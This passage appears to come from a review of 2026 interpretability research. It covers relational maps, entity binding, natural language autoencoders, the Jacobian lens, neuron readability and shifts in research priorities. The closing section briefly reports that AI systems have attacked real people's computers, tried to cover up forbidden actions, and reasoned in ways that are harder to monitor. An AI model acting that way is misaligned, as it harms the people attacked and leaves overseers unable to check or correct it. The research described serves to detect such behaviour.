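The maps can also reveal facts that a model doesn't output. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, the model usually repeats "Oslo". On nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was true 2 per cent of the time. Applying the map to the last mention of the subject, such as "England", gave the true answer 54 per cent of the time.

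### Why some relations fit and others don't

Xia and Kalita found that a matrix alone works far better for word forms than for other relations. When they added a shift, the resulting map matched GPT-J's answers 95 per cent of the time for word forms and 61 per cent for other relations. In Llama 7B, adding the shift raised the match from 56 to 68 per cent for plurals in four languages, but from 19 to 70 per cent for the colours of things. The shift is the same for every subject, so it can't distinguish a banana from a strawberry, but it probably moves the output towards colour words in general. Xia and Kalita didn't test whether the models use these maps.

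In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) argue that a linear map's success depends less on the relation than on what the subject's hidden state already contains. In OLMo-3-7B, the maps matched the model's answer 87.5 per cent of the time for capitals and 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. To predict such differences, the researchers built a matrix from the neutral prompt "… is known for", using other subjects of the same type and no information about the relation. They checked how highly this matrix ranked the model's answer for each relation. Across 28 relations, the typical rank had a correlation of 0.74 with the success of the relation's own map.

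This fits the theory that a subject's vector is a sum of its attributes, because a matrix can more easily pick out an attribute that makes up a large part of the sum. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the country 96 per cent of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it named the father only 11 per cent of the time.

The number of possible answers also affects how well a map scores. Maps for the gender of a name did better than the neutral matrix predicted, since there are only two answers, while maps for fathers and chief executives did worse. Scoring only the first token of each answer also makes some relations look easier than they are. When the model was asked where people had studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always produced "University" would score 59 per cent without any information about the person. Rohweder and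 colleagues used the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues had built, so the same flaw may have inflated some of the earlier scores.

### Hierarchies

Relations can also form chains, as when a spaniel is a dog and a dog is an animal. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) fitted maps from an item's hidden state to the hidden state of the category above it, using four Llama and Qwen models and five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting, such as Asia and Africa for places.

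The decoding score is the share of items for which the map identifies the right category. The steering score is how often the model prefers a new category after the direction for the true category is subtracted and the direction for the new one is added. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Maps fitted | Number of maps | Decoding | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 1 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
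| One per depth | 3 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| One per domain | 5 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One per domain and depth | 12 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A map thus carries over fairly well from one depth to another, but less well between domains, especially for steering. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one domain and used it on another, decoding often still worked, but steering succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. Steering with random directions of the same length succeeded about once in 700 attempts, so success depends on which direction is used.

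Good decoding doesn't guarantee good steering even within a domain. For organisms, Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 on decoding and 0.12 on steering. Echo features could produce this kind of gap, though Sakata and colleagues didn't test for them.

An edit to one level can affect the levels above it. After an edit that moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. Across all such edits to places, the country changed in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 per cent and the continent in 63 per cent. If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should not change twice as often as the country. The direction for "part of Morocco" probably also contains information about Africa. The levels don't always agree. The maps correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean but, one level up, as a fish.

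### Relations that the text sets up

The weights can't store who bit whom in a new story, so the model has to build that relation in its hidden states. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds one tag to the hidden states of the first person and country, and another to those of the second:

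state at "France" = vector for France + tag for first country

state at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + tag for second country

They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, so that the effects of particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags but leave the countries unchanged. They did the same for the people. The table shows LLaMA-30B's accuracy, measured against the original text.

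| Tags swapped | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With two possible answers, an accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

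Tags from one task can partly work in another. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the original tags and 0.33 for guessing. Tags from short biographies gave only 0.47. Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested used such tags, but they also found a question-answering task that a model solved by a different method.

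### A grid for whole passages

In that experiment each person had one attribute. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used passages in which each person or object has several attributes, with sentences such as "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin". They numbered the people and the relations in order of first appearance. If Jose is the second person and residence is the second relation, "Berlin" gets the pair (2, 2).

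In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers from the hidden state at a word like "Berlin". The hidden states formed a rough grid when plotted along the two main directions, with people on one axis and relations on the other. This held in five domains, including cities, countries and occupations. Relations with similar meanings also lay close together, so the grid reflects more than order.

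To find out whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions in the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Sean lives in Perm. The model has to identify the relation from the example and apply it to Jose. They moved the hidden state at "Berlin" towards 10,000 different points on the plane and recorded the logit of "Berlin". The logit was highest in the cell for the second person and second relation, and fell as the state moved away. Shifting the example's hidden state one step along the relation axis lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the answer for the next relation. Larger disturbances within the plane greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbances in random directions had little effect.

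It is less certain that different domains share one grid. Directions fitted in one domain predicted the numbers unevenly in others. The fit improved after Dai and colleagues shifted one domain's hidden states to match the other's. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell, which guarantees that each cell's average lands in the right place, so the improvement is weak evidence of a shared grid.

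### Several routes to the same answer

A tag for "second pair" suggests that models look up facts by their order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this is only one of three methods that models use together. They ran a model on two texts:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

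They then took the hidden state at the end of the second question, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the model's run on the first text. The model should answer "jam" if that state records "the second pair", "ale" if it records "the pair with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

The models used position, the name and the direct pointer, in proportions that depended on the place in the list. With 20 pairs or groups, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and models relied more on the name or the direct pointer. Many other answers there came from neighbouring groups, as if the model had only an approximate record of the position. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

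The direct pointer is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model therefore can't find "Tim" by searching for a state that contains information about tea, and needs another way to refer to it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three methods in a formula, with a bell curve around the recorded position and a sharp peak for each of the other two methods. Its predictions of one model's answer probabilities scored about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all answers as equally likely. The combined formula still worked when they put filler sentences between the groups, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the record of position almost vanished in the first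 half of the text, except for the first group.

Models seem to track position by counting facts instead of tokens. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026), the hidden state after a question about Carol resembled the typical state for second facts, not third ones, in at least 96 per cent of cases. This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt, who changed the models' record of token positions and found almost no effect.

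Zhou also averaged the change in hidden state between a question about the first fact and one about the second. Adding the resulting vector in new lists of four facts, along with similar vectors for other pairs of positions, made Qwen2.5-7B answer from the intended fact 84 per cent of the time, Gemma 3 4B 54 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 36 per cent. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts, these rates fell to 44.5, 42 and 14 per cent.

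Models learn this arrangement during pretraining. At 5 billion training tokens, OLMo-2-7B's hidden state after a question depended on the name in the question. By 42 billion tokens, it depended on the order of the facts, although the model still answered only half of the questions correctly.

### From pairs to who did what to whom

Most of these experiments don't test whether a model represents who did what to whom. In "Petra eats the buckwheat", the roles are obvious because buckwheat can't eat Petra, so the model only has to link the two, and a shared tag is enough for that. In "the dog bit the man", a shared tag would link the dog to the man without showing which of them bit the other.

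Zhou comes closest to testing this, using facts such as "Alice loves Bob". The hidden state after a question depended on which fact the question concerned and whether it asked who loves or who is loved. Together, these two factors explained 65 to 82 per cent of the variation between questions, depending on the model. That is good evidence that models represent roles in simple sentences, but it doesn't cover negation, reported beliefs or nested clauses. Dai and colleagues also leave open what happens when someone's role changes as a story develops. Their passages are artificial, and on real documents they found the grid only where the text resembled the examples they had used to fit it.

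The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that this requires representations made of reusable parts. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that most tests of neural networks examine only behaviour, which a network can often get right through a shortcut. The binding experiments provide some of the missing evidence about representations, because a tag that works with any name, and even in another task, is a reusable part in roughly Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

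A tag can also record a relation that goes against a stereotype. Dai and colleagues used texts that imply that a nurse is male and a chief executive is female. From the hidden state at "female", their method identified the right person 94 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for texts that fit the stereotype. This shows that the hidden state contained the correct relation, though the model's answer could still follow the stereotype.

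Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings of this kind justify attributing some understanding to language models. They distinguish having a concept, tracking facts about the world, and grasping a principle that connects many facts. In their view, models combine mechanisms for all three with memorised text and shallow rules of thumb, often using several in parallel for one task, as Claude does when it gets from Dallas to Austin by both a direct and an indirect route. They therefore ask which mechanisms handle a particular task, rather than whether language models in general understand.

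They regard this use of several mechanisms in parallel as a difference from human thought, but it may only be a difference of degree. People also find facts both by name and by order, as the words "former" and "latter" show, and Zhou cites evidence that people recall the first person mentioned most easily. Using several methods is therefore a weak reason to deny that a model understands, and a better reason not to generalise from one successful test. A model that correctly answers questions about three people may be relying on their order, which becomes unreliable in the middle of a list of twenty.

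## Neurons, workspaces and verbal descriptions as ways to read a model, 2026

The binding experiments worked because the researchers already knew which relation to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't require that knowledge, but they have their own faults. In 2026 researchers tried three other ways of reading a model. One uses a language model to describe a hidden state in sentences, another lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to use, and the third goes back to single neurons, which many researchers had given up on.

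### Descriptions that rebuild a hidden state

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced an autoencoder that turns a hidden state into text instead of a list of feature strengths. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes in a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a short description. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the hidden state came from, receives only the description and outputs a hidden state ĥ.

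Training minimises the average squared reconstruction error, |h − ĥ|². The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text. Its training makes a description more likely if it leads to a smaller error.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer hidden state as an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text leading up to each hidden state, and trained both parts on those summaries. After this training, the two parts together explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, and the main training raised that to 60 to 80 per cent.

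### Why a false description can rebuild a state well

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The two parts could develop a code in which "banana" stands for French legal documents, and the error would still be low. Starting from summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its initial behaviour both make this less likely. To check for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text must carry most of the information.

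False details are harder to remove. Suppose a hidden state is (1, 0), where the first number tracks how strongly the text concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty and the second tracks one of its kings, whom the text doesn't mention. The reconstructor might turn the true but vague description "Asian history" into (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.16. It might turn a description that wrongly mentions the king into (1, 0.3), with an error of 0.09. Training would then favour the false description, because the king's name conveys the dynasty well.

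The real errors are similar. For example, a description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never cited. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although reconstruction kept improving. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims to trust. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

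Rereading the text is enough to check a description's claims about it, but there is no similar way to check claims about what the model has worked out. Because the reconstructor starts with the model's own layers, it might rebuild the hidden state well from a description that mostly quoted the preceding text and revealed little about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer from a hidden state something that the original model never used.

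Editing the descriptions provides better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They took the description at the line break, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's hidden state, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time.

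That edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token of the formula made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't introduce any of the numbers the model then wrote, so the description seems to have captured something the model used to choose its answer.

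### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reads hidden states as lists of single words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the readout directly to a middle layer's hidden state. It works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, because the model can represent the same concept along different directions in different layers. If a middle layer represents "orange" as (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1) to match the readout's row for "orange", the logit lens gives "orange" a score of zero.

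The Jacobian lens corrects for such changes. If someone nudges the hidden state at layer ℓ and position *t*, the final hidden states at that position and later ones also shift. For a small nudge, the shift is a matrix, called the Jacobian, times the nudge. In any single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to do with it. The researchers therefore averaged over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

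J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over positions t and t′ ≥ t

They then applied the normal final steps, with *W* as the readout:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ·h))

In the "orange" example, *J* rotates (1, 0) to (0, 1), so "orange" now gets a high score. Each token also has its own direction at each layer, the corresponding row of W·J_ℓ, which researchers can add or remove. Hernandez and colleagues had used the same kind of approximation for one relation at a time.

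Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add very noisy gradients to the average. They sorted the hidden states into clusters, fitted a Jacobian to each, and combined the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. This version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the average did.

In one test of the original lens, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still. In the last few layers, it gave the rest of "crookedly". Its output was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

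### A small set of concepts that the model can report

Usually no more than about 25 of the lens directions are meaningfully active at once. J-space is the researchers' name for the set of hidden states that combine a small number of these directions, each with a positive strength. It isn't a flat subspace. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of all the directions may reach every possible hidden state, and only the limit on how many are active keeps the J-space small. The J-space part of a hidden state accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance at any layer.

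The main experiment tested whether this small part matters more than the rest. For each concept, the researchers recorded the hidden state after a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. While it did so, they replaced the vector for its choice with the vector for a different item.

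| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

When the researchers also held the relevant lens directions at their original strengths, the remainder had no effect, so it seems to influence the answer only through the J-space.

The lens selects directions for their effect on output, so they should have some advantage in a test of what the model says. The researchers also scaled all the changes to the same size, although a part with 6.5 per cent of the variance is naturally only about a quarter (√0.065) as long as the whole vector. The table therefore shows that the J-space part is far more effective for its length, but not how much it contributes in ordinary use.

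More surprisingly, the J-space also matters for reasoning that the model doesn't express. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, parsed its input and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its activity available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the adjustments that keep their body upright. The comparison is only about function. A transformer has no recurrent loops like the brain's, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

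Much of what a model learns about language stays outside the J-space, even while the model is using it. In one experiment, the model read the same passage after each of two questions. When asked to predict the next word, it correctly gave an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the top lens words. When asked which part of speech would come next, it also answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared among them at three positions in the passage. The model used the grammar both times, but the name of the category entered the J-space only when the question was about parts of speech.

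The lens also showed reactions that suit an assistant, such as empathy or concern about safety, in a post-trained model's J-space while the model was still processing the user's message. The base model lacked the assistant's point of view. Having a fixed speaker therefore affects how the model processes a request, as well as how it replies.

In *J-space, open models*, Elie tested some of these ideas on openly available models. Their layers fell into similar early, middle and late blocks. But the effect of a nudge to the middle layers faded steadily with distance through the text, without leveling off in the first 1,500 tokens. The lens directions also changed with the text used for the average. Elie isn't an expert in the field and had an AI agent run most of the experiments, so these results are tentative.

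### The return to neurons

In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued that researchers don't need a translation because a network's own neurons are already readable. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. Earlier work had found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation was superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. If a network packs concepts together arbitrarily, reading its neurons one by one is hopeless. Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence.

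Part of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a feature for cars that appeared to spread into neurons for dogs, and took this as a network storing one concept among others. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and knows of no second published example. The last layer of InceptionV1 also had almost no readable neurons. When Cammarata retrained the model with a modernised architecture but the same size and data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

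On this account, most neurons that still seem to mix concepts grew outwards from one starting point, through a process Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated things.

In many current language models, a neuron computes

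a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

and adds a·w to the hidden state. The vectors *g*, *u* and *w* are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Because *a* can be positive or negative, the neuron can add either *w* or −*w*, and its two signs, or poles, can do different jobs. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

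The 90 per cent figure is a preliminary estimate that depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. The definition of a job matters especially under the idea of recursive generalisation, because a patient researcher can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts. Tracking how a neuron develops during training is a better test than finding a plausible link afterwards.

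### Goodfire's measurements and a reply

On 10 November, Cammarata and four colleagues published more systematic measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. If a model's loss were 2, this would be a rise of 0.058, which would lower the typical probability of the true token by about 6 per cent.

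Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and how later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a second, rare mode in which it responds to tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated functions.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, and detectors for single tokens in untrained networks also do well on similar tests. In a harder test, a neuron was switched off and its strong activations were replaced with ones a model predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair,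 which is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do when they are strongly active.

Other researchers had reached similar conclusions before Goodfire did. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace the steps behind a model's outputs. But Goodfire has a commercial interest in the question. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes tests by outsiders more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

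*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous critic inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation of a single prediction would have about 286,000 parts, too many for anyone to read.

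inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent leaves out an expert that processes every token. Ranking all of the model's active neurons together, it needs 12 per cent of them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, though this may not be true of the model that Goodfire studied. These results concern sparsity and don't test the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

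### What a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have the same effect on the model's output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add to the hidden state. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", which is the name of the Gospel's author and part of the tool's name, John the Ripper. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name.

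In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This result, from another company, supports much of Goodfire's position. But the "John" example shows how much the result depends on the definition of a concept. The neuron adds the same word for two different people, so it has one output but more than one meaning, and something else in the model has to distinguish the two. The lens also names only concepts that fit in a single token, so it could miss a second contribution that no single word describes.

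Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to studying neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If this holds widely, directions change less between layers than one might expect from the case for the Jacobian lens. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

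### What the two views predict

Superposition and recursive generalisation can both produce a neuron that responds to several things, but they lead to different expectations elsewhere.

| Test | If networks pack concepts arbitrarily | If neurons grow by generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Give the network less room | Unrelated concepts share a neuron | Neurons cover broader concepts |
| Follow a mixed neuron through training | New responses need no link to old ones | New responses branch off from old ones |
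| Train again from another random seed | Concepts mix in new, unrelated combinations | Mixtures again consist of related concepts |
| Look at later neurons | Some recover a concept from a combination of mixed neurons | Few need to |

Cammarata's evidence supports the right-hand column on network size and training history, and no one has found a second circuit like the car and the dogs. However, the strongest results come from image models, and a photo classifier may need far fewer concepts than a model of all written text.

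The two views could also be true of different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress concepts in the hidden state but not in the neurons. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072) write to a hidden state of 768 numbers, so their output directions have to overlap even if each neuron represents a single concept. Linsefors argues that if the neurons were in superposition as well, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting it would probably not be worthwhile. If so, evidence that neurons are readable would do little to weaken the case for superposition in hidden states, where researchers usually apply sparse autoencoders.

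### Whether labels explain relations

A complete list of labelled neurons would not by itself explain how concepts relate to each other. For example, labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten character-counting features would not show the curve that they form. Labels are even less helpful for relations described in a text. Neurons for "dog", "bit" and "man" could be active in the same way whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. A list of MLP neurons also leaves out attention heads, which make many of the connections between one part of a text and another.

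Tracing how neurons affect each other is more promising. Arora, Wu and colleagues do this, as do Tigges and colleagues. Such a trace could show that a neuron for Dallas activates one for Texas. It would still need to include the tags and positions that distinguish one person's facts from another's.

A list of words from the Jacobian lens can't show who bit whom either. A natural language autoencoder can describe the event in a full sentence, but specific details like that are the ones it most often gets wrong.

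### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

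Lindsey's main reason is that developers already need such methods. AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted. What models write is also becoming a less reliable guide to what they represent. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the need for such methods urgent, but it doesn't imply that a full decomposition is impossible.

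Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress directly. Two leading teams have now stepped back from trying to explain whole networks, while Goodfire argues that this goal is closer than most researchers thought.

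Anthropic's team is continuing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise what they learn in training to new situations. Lindsey describes this as studying model cognition at different levels of abstraction, which doesn't require an account of every component.
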